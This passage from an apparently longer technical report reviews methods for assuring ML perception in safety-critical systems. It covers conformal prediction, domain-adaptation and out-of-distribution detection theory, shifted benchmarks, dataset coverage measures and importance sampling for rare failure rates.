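*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) tests prediction sets on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs in which a few species are common and most are rare. Each set lists possible species for a photograph, and the target was for 90% of sets overall to include the correct one. The sets contained only 1.57 species on average, but for 421 of the 1,081 species, they included the correct answer at most half the time.

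One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class. With a target of 90%, this takes at least nine calibration examples per class. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the method has to include that class in every set. On the plant data, this left no species below 50%, but the average set grew to 780 species. A set that large is useless to a botanist, and the equivalent for a car would be a warning on every frame. Ding and colleagues' compromise, which adjusts each score for how common the species is, gave sets averaging 2.57 species but left 180 species below 50%.

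Some classes have no calibration examples. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a threshold for such a class from the classifier's weights, which indicate how easily the model confuses that class with others. On ImageNet, this raised coverage for the worst-covered class without calibration data by 5.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 11.0. The guarantee still applies only to average coverage.

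With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, Octadion and colleagues could not show an improvement in the worst class, even when they chose thresholds by looking at the test labels. The median species in the plant data has only three examples outside the training set. When a test shows no improvement for a rare class, the test may therefore simply have been too small.

When conditions change, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the calibration data and the new data. A distance of 0.01 barely affects a 90% guarantee, which becomes 89%, but it lowers a 99.99% guarantee to 98.99%, raising the permitted miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The same increase applies to an ordinary test score.

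Barber and colleagues limit the loss of coverage by giving more weight to calibration data that are likely to resemble the present, such as the most recent. In their test on Australian electricity data, the share of true values that fell inside ordinary prediction intervals dropped far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the share for weighted intervals stayed near it. Recent data are a fair guide to the next reading when conditions drift gradually, as electricity use does, but not when they change suddenly, as when a car drives out of a tunnel into a snowstorm.

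### What unlabelled images can't settle

Images from new conditions are cheap to record but expensive to label, so developers would like to adapt a model with unlabelled ones. This is called domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what has to be true for it to work. The learner gets labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new, and there are three common assumptions:

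- The old and new images are similar, as measured by the sets on which two of the available classifiers disagree.
- At least one available classifier has a low error rate in both conditions.
- Any given image has the same correct label in both conditions, which is known as covariate shift.

The first two assumptions together are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the third, covariate shift, can't replace either of them. If covariate shift holds with only one of the other two, then however many examples an algorithm gets, there is some case in which it has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of at least 50%.

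A row of images can illustrate the proof for the first and third assumptions. The old images occupy the odd positions and all show a clear road. The new images occupy the even positions, so the two sets are as similar as they can be without sharing an image. In one case the new images all show a clear road too, and in the other they all show a pedestrian. The learner receives the same data in both cases. Whatever classifier it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no image occurs in both sets.

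These theorems assume that the learner gets no labels from the new conditions. For the case just described, the classifiers' VC dimension must also be much smaller than the number of possible images. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of images that the classifiers can label in every possible way.) For the other case, the classifiers must include a nested family, such as rules that compare one measurement with different thresholds. The theorems describe worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that domain adaptation often works in practice.

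A popular remedy is to give more weight to old images that resemble the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues construct two cases that look nearly identical by the usual measures of similarity. Reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to almost zero in one case and raises it from almost zero to 100% in the other.

The argument with the row of images applies to testing as well as learning. A tester can use unlabelled November images to check whether the camera now records different things, but not whether the detector still labels them correctly, unless the tester assumes something about the labels. Even a small labelled sample from November can rule out the worst cases, which no number of unlabelled images can do.

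### Why no detector can flag everything unfamiliar

If a system could recognise every unfamiliar input, it could slow down or hand over to a driver, and the failure rate on such inputs would matter much less. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to do this. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone. To meet their standard for learning, the algorithm must approach the best achievable performance as it gets more data, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

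If unfamiliar inputs can be anything, no useful class of models can reliably tell them from familiar ones, because the two can overlap. For example, a blurred figure at a bus stop could be a pedestrian or a type of statue the model has never seen, and no rule based on the image can be right in both cases.

Fang and colleagues show that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can't be learned if the models have a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input as unfamiliar, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs as familiar. Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, a basic type, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition in principle because it can produce only finitely many images, but the number is too large for the theorem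 to be reassuring in practice.

Another setting, closer to practice, has only finitely many familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single model can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and every possible kind of unfamiliar data at once. Fang and colleagues expect detection to succeed when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, and advise against hoping for one detector that works everywhere.

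In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider these results too pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, called non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of data needed can differ from case to case. This helps explain why detectors often succeed, but it is less useful for a safety argument, because a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be can't tell how much data is enough.

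### Test sets with deliberate changes

Shifted test sets show how real models perform when conditions change, whereas theory describes the worst cases. Hendrycks and Dietterich created an early one, ImageNet-C, in 2019 by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise, fog and snow, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, correctly classified about 76% of the clean images but only about 39% of the corrupted ones.

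For the 2019 dataset ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects at home. They told the workers which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those classes, models scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

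WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur in real use. In one, Camelyon17, a model learns to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from three hospitals and is tested on images from another. A standard model correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals but only 70.3% of those from the new one. The task and the disease were the same, and much of the difference came from how each hospital stained and scanned its samples.

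These numbers come from old models, and newer ones do far better. The old results are still good evidence that a model can have an excellent score in one setting and a mediocre one in another. But none of the three test sets measures how often a system will fail in use, because they don't match how often each condition occurs there. ImageNet-C gives fog and digital compression equal weight, and overturned chairs are more common in ObjectNet than in real kitchens.

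*When and How Severely* (2026) disturbed the input of a model that plans a car's path and recorded how strong the disturbance had to be before the path's error exceeded a set limit. It also graded the severity of 4,156 failures in seven scenarios. The model exceeded the limit at a weaker disturbance when keeping its lane than at stop signals, but only 2.9% of its lane-keeping failures were in the two most severe grades, compared with 11.8% at stop signals. A single threshold for all driving would hide this difference, and ranking scenarios only by the disturbance needed to exceed the limit would make lane keeping look like the greater problem.

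### Accuracy that moves together, and accuracy that doesn't

A model's score on familiar data often predicts its score on changed data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested hundreds of models and found that, for many kinds of change, the models fall close to a single line when their accuracy on the new data is plotted against their accuracy on the old. On ImageNetV2, for example, models that were better on the old images were also better on the new ones, although nearly all did worse on the new images.

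A developer can use such a line to predict how well a new model will do in changed conditions, but only after someone has tested other models on labelled images from those conditions. The line also describes average accuracy, so two detectors at the same point on it could miss entirely different pedestrians.

Under some changes in conditions, a model's accuracy on familiar data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with almost the same accuracy at the training hospitals differed widely at the new one. The correlation was also weak for some artificial corruptions. Teney and colleagues later showed that it can be negative, in which case choosing the model with the best score on familiar data means choosing a worse one for the new conditions.

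CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the web, was a more encouraging exception to the pattern. It matched an older network, ResNet-101, on ImageNet, where both scored 76.2%, but on ObjectNet it scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. A model trained on varied data can be far more robust than you would expect from its ImageNet score, which is a good reason not to apply a trend line measured on one family of models to another.

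### What a web-trained model has already seen

Scores like CLIP's are hard to interpret because the web images used for training include blurred photographs, foggy streets and overturned chairs, so the test conditions may not be new to the model. In 2023, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the web images most similar to the test images, so that the training set was no closer to the tests than ImageNet is, and trained CLIP again. It lost accuracy on some test sets but remained strong overall, so near-copies of test images could not explain most of its success.

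*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed whole styles of image from the training data. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other artistic renditions than models trained on a mixture. Training on the general type of image mattered more than training on something close to a particular test image.

Li and colleagues concluded in *LAION-C* (2025) that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are now familiar to models trained on web data. They made six new kinds of distortion that such data are unlikely to contain. These were difficult for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on the same images.

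A manufacturer that wants its detector to work in fog benefits if the model trained on fog. But the model's score in fog is then misleading as evidence that it will cope with conditions nobody has photographed. To judge whether a score is evidence of that, an assessor would have to know what is in the training data, which developers of the largest models seldom publish.

### Finding unknown objects on the road

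Driving has its own benchmarks for unfamiliar objects. A model that labels every pixel of a street scene can assign only the classes in its training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model trained on Cityscapes, a street dataset without a class for dogs. The model can't label the dog correctly, so the best it can do is detect that the dog belongs to none of its classes.

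Blum and colleagues introduced Fishyscapes in 2019 to measure this ability. Some of its images are Cityscapes scenes with animals and other foreign objects pasted in, and others come from Lost and Found, which has staged obstacles. SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Chan and colleagues released in 2021, uses real photographs. One of its two tests has 100 images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and the other has 327 images focused on obstacles on the road ahead.

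In these tests, a method gives each pixel a score for how unusual it is. A common measure is the false positive rate at 95% recall, the share of ordinary pixels that the method flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unusual ones. By 2023 a method called RbA had brought this down to 4.6% on the first SegmentMeIfYouCan test and 0.08% on the second, with average precisions of about 94% and 95%.

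A rate of 0.08% corresponds to 800 pixels in an image of a million. Software can easily ignore them if they are scattered, but if they form one patch in the middle of the lane, the car may brake unnecessarily. The 95% is also measured in pixels, so a method can reach it by flagging nearly all of a large trailer while completely missing a small child's toy.

Results for whole frames are easier to translate into practical consequences. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of ordinary ones, and that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A camera taking ten frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour, of which three or four are unfamiliar. The monitor flags nearly all of them but also raises about 360 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms average less than one an hour, a tester would need about 108,000 independent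 ordinary frames without an alarm.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A monitor also needs a definition of "unfamiliar", and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows how easily definitions can differ. For a car sold in Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the operating domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may have had too few examples to learn it. A third sign is in the training data, but the model may have failed to learn it because the developers tuned the model for the best average score. A monitor that compares images only with the training data may well flag the second sign but has no basis for flagging the third.

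Different kinds of unfamiliar input also need different detection methods. An unknown object changes only part of an image, while fog changes all of it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use one method that scores individual pixels and another that compares the whole image with the training data. They found no benchmark for detecting whole-image changes in models that label every pixel, so they added artificial fog to the Lost and Found dataset. This also let them test fog and unknown obstacles together. They note that most methods for detecting unknown objects train on examples of such objects. A good score on a benchmark with similar objects is therefore weaker evidence that a method will detect other kinds.

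Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, because unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and the model can fail on familiar ones. The pedestrians that SMIRK missed at the edge of the frame support this. They came from the same simulator as the training images, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might have flagged none of them. A monitor that stopped the car for every unusual but harmless advertisement would score well on OOD detection but disrupt driving.

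Counting a monitor's errors on 100 hand-picked images measures its performance only on those images. Someone choosing strange objects for a road benchmark in 2010 might have thought of a dog, a mattress and a fallen tree, but probably not an electric scooter. A detector may classify a scooter rider as an ordinary pedestrian with high confidence, in which case many monitors would not raise an alarm.

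## Measuring how much of the operating domain a dataset covers

Coverage is the share of the operating domain that a dataset contains, once somebody has decided how to divide the domain into parts.

European aviation guidance treats coverage as two properties, which the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) defines. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operating domain, and representative if its main characteristics are distributed similarly to those in operation. The two conflict because adding rare cases makes a dataset more complete but less representative.

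Developers want high coverage because they expect it to mean fewer failures in use. Hardly anyone has tested whether it does.

### Counting combinations of attributes

To measure combinatorial coverage, a tester picks a number t, lists every valid combination of t attribute values, and calculates the share that appears in at least one image. The tester first has to divide continuous attributes, such as visibility, into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains.

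Hawkins's stop-sign detector has three attributes with four levels and three with three levels. Two four-level attributes combine in 16 ways, a four-level and a three-level attribute in 12, and two three-level attributes in 9. The total number of pairs of values is therefore

3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183

Each image contains 15 of these pairs, one for every pair of attributes, so a few dozen well-chosen images can contain all 183. A set of 30 images that did so would have 100% pair coverage, but it would contain at most 600 of the 847 combinations of three values (71%) and at most 30 of the 1,728 full combinations (1.7%).

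Software testers often test combinations of no more than two or three settings because most faults in ordinary programs depend on only a few settings. It is unclear whether neural network failures follow the same pattern.

A high coverage score can also come from a short list of attributes. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a model that marks railway track in images taken from trains and trams. Their 1,000 test images contained 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. But they had chosen the labels by hand, and the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the lack of fog did not lower the score. When they added synthetic fog to every image, the model's mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true pixels, averaged over classes) fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

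### How the size of the cells changes the answer

Measuring coverage of numerical inputs requires deciding how finely to divide them. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured coverage for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the altitude difference into 100 bins, the aircraft's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which makes 192,000 cells. Their 1.97 million rows of simulation data fell into only 6,455 of those cells, or 3.4%.

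They then removed cells in which a collision seemed impossible or unlikely. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can't come within 100 feet of another in five seconds if they start more than 367 feet apart. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. The second rule is less reliable, since a pilot descending away from the other aircraft 40 seconds before they meet can still climb back towards it. The data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining cells, or 2.6%. The removed cells included more than two thirds of those the data had covered.

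The simulations had served other purposes, so low coverage was to be expected, but the figure depends heavily on how the bins are chosen. The other aircraft flew level in every simulation, so Stefani and colleagues gave its vertical speed a single bin. With the 32 bins of their original division, the same data would cover about 0.1% of the cells. Ten bins for altitude, four for vertical speed and six for time would make only 240 cells, and the same simulations might fill nearly all of them.

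The list of empty cells is more useful than the percentage, because engineers can turn each empty cell into a new simulation. Stefani and colleagues call full coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. A filled cell shows that somebody ran a test there, but the system may have given the wrong advice during that test.

### Comparing proportions

Checking whether a dataset is representative means comparing its mix of conditions with the mix expected in operation. In a second DLR paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues propose a method for this. They found the chi-squared test, a standard way to compare distributions, unsuitable for large datasets. The test shows whether a difference is too big to be due to chance, and in a large enough dataset even a harmless difference is too big.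 For example, if it rains in 10% of operation and in 10.1% of two million independent records, the test rejects the dataset.

The researchers instead calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each attribute:

D = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the expected share of condition x and Q(x) is its share in the data. D is 0 when the shares match exactly. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent, values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. A condition missing from the data would make D infinite, so they assign it a share of one in a million.

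These thresholds are too lenient for rare conditions. If a condition occurs in 1 of every 1,000 inputs and the dataset has no example of it, D is only about 0.006, which counts as excellent. At 1 in 100, D is about 0.08, which still counts as good, even if the system fails every time the condition occurs.

Checking one attribute at a time also overlooks missing combinations. A dataset can have the right amount of fog and the right amount of darkness but no fog at night. The DLR researchers leave this to a separate check of attribute pairs.

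### Distance in a learned feature space

Camera images rarely come with a full list of attributes, but a tester can use a neural network to compare them. The network's inner layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and images that the network treats alike get similar numbers. The tester can then measure how far the features of each image from operation are from those of the nearest test image. A large distance suggests a gap in the test set.

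Turning these distances into a percentage is awkward, and Stefani and colleagues review several attempts. Drawing a single boundary around all the test images does not account for holes inside it. Drawing a sphere around each image gives a result that depends on the radius and can exceed 100%. Estimating how densely the images fill each region works better when there are many dimensions.

The method can find a gap only if the network represents the difference between the inputs, whichever formula is used. If a detector gives a scooter rider almost the same features as a person on foot, the distance between them is close to zero and the tester sees no gap, even though this is the confusion that matters. Using a different network for the measurement may help, but that network will also fail to represent some differences. The MLEAP Consortium tried four kinds of speech features to measure how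 well a set of air traffic radio recordings covered what people say, and found that none captured meaning.

A plot can also look better without any new information. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a simpler method that projects data onto the few directions in which they vary most. The consortium applied it to Airbus photographs of damaged aircraft. Only 37 showed lightning strikes, and these were thinly scattered on the plot. After the team added 20 altered copies of each example, the plot filled out. The copies contained no kind of lightning damage that was missing from the originals, but the consortium took the fuller plot as a sign that the data had become more complete.

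The consortium plotted the data for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, to check its expectation that a complete and representative dataset would produce an even plot. The dataset is complete because it comes from lookup tables that list every case, but the plot showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance between manoeuvres.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

All these measures compare a dataset with something the tester already has, such as a list of attributes or a second collection of images. The Good–Turing estimate instead uses the number of kinds of scene that appear exactly once in the dataset. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

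Suppose a team draws 10,000 scenes at random from operation, sorts them into kinds and finds 20 kinds that appear only once. The estimated probability that the next scene is of a new kind is

20 / 10,000 = 0.2%

To see why, suppose one scene is removed at random from the collection. The probability that the other 9,999 include none of its kind is 0.2%, because this is true only of the 20 scenes whose kind occurs once. The next scene the team records is about as likely to be of a new kind. Chance could easily have produced 11 or 29 such scenes instead of 20, so the true probability is probably between about 0.1% and 0.3%.

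A discovery curve plots the number of kinds found against the number of scenes examined. The slope at the end of the curve approximates the Good–Turing estimate. Here the slope is about one new kind per 500 scenes.

Unlike combinatorial coverage, this estimate can go directly into a safety calculation. If the system failed on every new kind of scene, its failure rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times a limit of 1 in 10,000. The system may handle many new kinds well, but the estimate can't show which.

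The result depends on how finely the team defines a kind. These invented figures describe the same 10,000 scenes.

| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance that the next scene is new |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | 2 | 0.02% |
| Object and what it is doing | 20 | 0.2% |
| Object, action, weather and light | 900 | 9% |
| Every visible detail | 10,000 | 100% |

Under the coarsest definition of a kind of scene, a deer standing in fog at night counts the same as any other deer, while under the finest, every scene is its own kind and the data cover only the scenes already recorded. A useful definition separates scenes when the difference could change whether the system fails, but the team doesn't fully know which differences those are. People also have to recognise a new kind when they see it. If they label the first scooter rider "pedestrian", the curve stays flat even though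 the data contain a new kind.

The scenes must also be drawn independently and at random from operation. If every event appears in two overlapping clips, no kind of event appears only once, so the estimate is zero no matter how much the dataset is missing. The discovery curve will also flatten if a fleet keeps driving the same streets, although it could rise again in a new city.

A related check is how well a catalogue of scenarios matches recorded driving. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. One is how much of the operating domain the recordings cover, and the other is how much of the recorded data fits a category in the catalogue. Data that fit no category indicate a gap in the catalogue, so a team could use them to extend a list such as CV-HAZOP.

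### Neuron coverage

Programmers often check which lines of a program their tests have run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. The tester needs access to the model's neuron outputs but doesn't need attributes or labels.

The analogy between code coverage and neuron coverage is weak. An untested line of code may contain a fault that only that line can cause. A neuron usually contributes to many decisions, so a network can use the same neurons to recognise one pedestrian and miss another.

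Experiments have not supported neuron coverage as a measure either. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images designed to raise it, and found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, made the images less natural and increased bias towards particular classes.

Sahu and Carlan made synthetic images that activated combinations of neurons that no image in their stop-sign test had activated. Their model missed 98.3% of the signs in these images, compared with 3.3% in the original test. These failures matter on the road only if a camera would produce such images.

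The result also depends on the threshold chosen. In MLEAP's test on the aircraft photographs, most of one middle layer was active at a threshold of 0.1, but at 0.55 the first half of the network was mostly inactive. The consortium advised against relying on a single threshold. It still took the pattern of activity as a hint that the data were representative, although the lightning-strike test set had only three images.

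### MLEAP's search for a usable method

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was a two-year project for EASA that ended in May 2024. The EU gave 1.475 million euros to Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find practical ways of meeting EASA's objectives for machine learning.

The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), identifies more than 15 factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. Some come from the system's requirements, such as its intended level of autonomy. Others come from how the team samples and labels the data, or from related qualities such as balance and how up to date the data are. The consortium found more than 80 assessment methods and selected about 20 to test.

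One of the more useful methods is to search for combinations of attributes with too few examples. In air traffic radio recordings, the least common combinations included women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents, so the team knew where to test the speech recogniser more closely. The method works only if someone has recorded such attributes, and the aircraft photographs had too few recorded attributes for it to be useful. Measuring the entropy of those photographs, roughly how varied their pixels are, was at best a coarse check.

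The consortium concluded that "no tested solution isolates even a subset of the influence factors". A low score could therefore come from missing conditions, poor labels or a quirk of the model, and an expert has to work out which. Comparing two datasets was easier than judging one on its own. The consortium said that a consistent way to judge whether a dataset matches the real world "remains an open challenge".

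DLR's two methods from 2026 give clearer numbers for completeness and representativeness, but they do so for collision avoidance systems with only a few numerical inputs. For camera images, a person or a program must first identify what each scene contains.

### Tagging scenes and searching for gaps

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automated this step for 90,000 scenes from the self-driving company Nuro. The tool records which of 68 types of conflict a scene contains, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The types come from an American study of human drivers.

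A mostly automatic tool labelled 10,000 scenes, and the researchers treated these labels as if people had made them. They trained Gemma 3, a model that processes images and text, on 8,000 of these scenes and used it to label the other 80,000. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller model, to reproduce Gemma's labels from features that the car's software had already computed. On the remaining 2,000 scenes labelled by the tool, SCOUT's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1, was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for Gemma. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, while Gemma took 69.4.

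Two of Gemma's figures are hard to reconcile. It got all 68 labels right in 76.2% of scenes, but only 84.5% of all labels right. If both figures are correct, it averaged about 44 mistakes in the scenes where it made any.

Even a low rate of false detections can hide a gap in coverage. If a type of conflict never occurred in the 90,000 scenes but SCOUT wrongly detected it in one scene in 1,000, it would seem to occur in 90 scenes. Yildiz and colleagues tested only whether SCOUT's output matches the labels, not whether a car fails more often in conflicts missing from its data.

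RISC, a method from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, starts from the conditions most likely to cause harm. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, had GPT-5.5 suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection, such as people partly hidden by vehicles, and kept those that simple software could tag. He weighted each condition by its severity, exposure, how hard it is to detect and how likely people are to trust the system too much. RISC adds up the weights for each image and selects the images with the highest totals.

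Hüger applied this to 1,000 street images and selected 200. The detector missed a pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5% of the selected images, compared with 34.0% of 200 random images. Most of this difference arises because only misses in risky conditions count. Only 366 of the 1,000 images had any risky condition, so a random sample would average at most about 37%, even if the detector missed a pedestrian in all 366.

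The detector was also very weak. It missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random images and 87.3% in the selected ones, so nearly any image with a few pedestrians would have revealed a failure. The selection itself partly depended on the detector's output, because an image counted as containing a small pedestrian only if the detector had found one. This tag therefore excluded images in which the detector had missed every pedestrian.

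RISC could not make up for conditions that were missing from the pool. Of the 1,000 images, two showed night or low light and three showed glare, and none of the glare images was among the 200. Most benchmark reports would be better if they followed Hüger's rule of reporting such gaps next to the score.

A proposal from Bosch and the University of Kassel goes further and asks whether each part of the domain has enough evidence. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, a 2025 paper, start from the safety requirements and list combinations of attributes to test, with larger combinations where safety depends on them. They would generate synthetic images for the ones that real data lack. A part of the domain, o, passes if

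P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where s is the system's performance, τ the required level and 1 − α the required confidence. A part can fail because the test contains too few images to judge or because the system is known to perform badly there, and only the second case shows a fault in the model. For confirmed weaknesses, the team would generate more training images and retrain.

This criterion is much stricter than counting a cell as covered after one image. As with Hawkins's combinations, showing a recall of 95% with 95% confidence requires nearly 60 signs in each part, all of them detected. Moustafa and colleagues present the method only as a concept, without an experiment, so nobody yet knows how well it finds gaps in practice.

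### Whether higher coverage means fewer failures

The most direct evidence links coverage to what a model has learned. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses set difference coverage, the proportion of combinations contained in one dataset but not in another. It cites an earlier finding that a dataset with greater coverage leads to a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) reports that coverage predicts classification errors better when combined with metric learning, which trains a model to place similar items close together. Both results are plausible, since a model will often do worse on combinations missing from its training data.

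The link is less direct for test data, because adding images to a test set doesn't change the system. The system becomes safer only if the new images reveal a failure and somebody fixes it, or if the developer responds to the result by restricting where the system operates. Stefani and colleagues compare this with an older model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the error reaches the output. Filling a cell meets only the first of these conditions.

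Adding a missing condition can expose a weakness. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic snow to their stop-sign images, the share of missed signs rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. However, they chose snow because it was an obvious omission, and they did not compare the result with an equal number of ordinary new images. They write that there is still no indication of how measures of data quality help find or reduce defects.

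A convincing experiment would use several test sets of the same size but with different coverage. Developers would fix the failures found with each set, then measure how often the resulting systems failed on a large random sample from operation. None of these studies did this. Testers would need about 235,000 independent images for each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 2 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

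## Estimating rare failure rates with targeted sampling and simulation

Nearly every run in a random test of a good system ends in success. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 10 million runs, about 100 of which are failures. A simulator, which generates traffic scenes and calculates how the vehicle responds, lets testers produce dangerous situations on demand. They can spend most of their runs where failures are likely, as long as they correct the estimate for oversampling those cases.

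### Drawing dangerous cases more often

In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous situations more often than they really occur, multiplies each failure by the ratio of the situation's true probability to its probability in the test, and averages over all runs:

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, and yᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's situation in operation, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test. The same weighting can apply to stratified fleet recordings, but a simulator can also generate situations the fleet has never recorded.

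Suppose a braking system never fails in ordinary conditions, but fails in 2% of approaches into low sun and 50% of approaches on wet, unlit nights. A tester runs 10,000 simulations.

| | Ordinary | Low sun | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operation | 99.89% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Share of test | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Runs | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Failures | 0 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Weight of each failure | – | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |
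| Total weight | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 0.7, and dividing by 10,000 gives a failure rate of 7 in 100,000. The standard error is about 3% of that rate. Random testing would need about 12 million runs to be as precise.

The tester can also correct the exposure figures later without repeating the runs. If wet nights turn out to be ten times as common as assumed, the same 10,000 runs give a rate of 52 in 100,000.

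### When the sampler misses a region

If the tester never thinks of wet nights, they might split the runs equally between ordinary conditions and low sun. The 5,000 runs in low sun produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 2 in 100,000. The calculated standard error is only 10% of the estimate, but the true rate is 3.5 times the estimate.

Drawing a tenth of the runs from the true mix is a sensible precaution, but those 1,000 runs would have only about a 5% chance of including a failure on a wet night. The first design has a similar weakness, because its 2,000 ordinary runs without a failure rule out only rates above about 1.5 in 1,000 for ordinary conditions, far higher than its overall estimate of 7 in 100,000. Targeted sampling saves runs only if the tester has good reason to believe that failures are concentrated in the conditions being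 targeted.

In theory, the estimate is unbiased if every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of selection. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is not enough in practice. Suppose a car crashes if its distance measurement is at least four standard deviations too long or three too short, and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. The crash probability is about 138 in 100,000, nearly all of it from measurements that are too short. A tester who draws errors centred on four standard deviations too long will get an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, 44 times too low. On average, the tester would need nearly 800 billion runs to draw one measurement short enough to cause a crash. The paper proves that the estimate's own error, as calculated from the runs, can look acceptable in such cases.

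They suggest estimating an upper limit instead. A neural network learns a boundary that encloses all the failures, and the tester estimates the probability that a case falls inside it. The guarantee holds only if making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. This is plausible when the gap between two cars shrinks, but much less plausible when the pixels of an image change.

Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, tried both approaches on a classifier for German traffic signs, adding random noise to every pixel of correctly classified images. They estimated that it misclassified about 2 in a million of these noisy images. Importance sampling needed about 419,000 samples for 10% precision, compared with 18.2 million for random sampling. The upper limit on the error rate was up to 14 times higher than the estimate.

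Their sampler was built around the most likely failures in each region. Finding the first 100 took 72 hours, and they stopped there although they knew there were many more. The estimate could therefore be too low, for the reason given in the 2020 paper. The estimate also describes failures under pixel noise, which does not represent rain or a dirty lens well.

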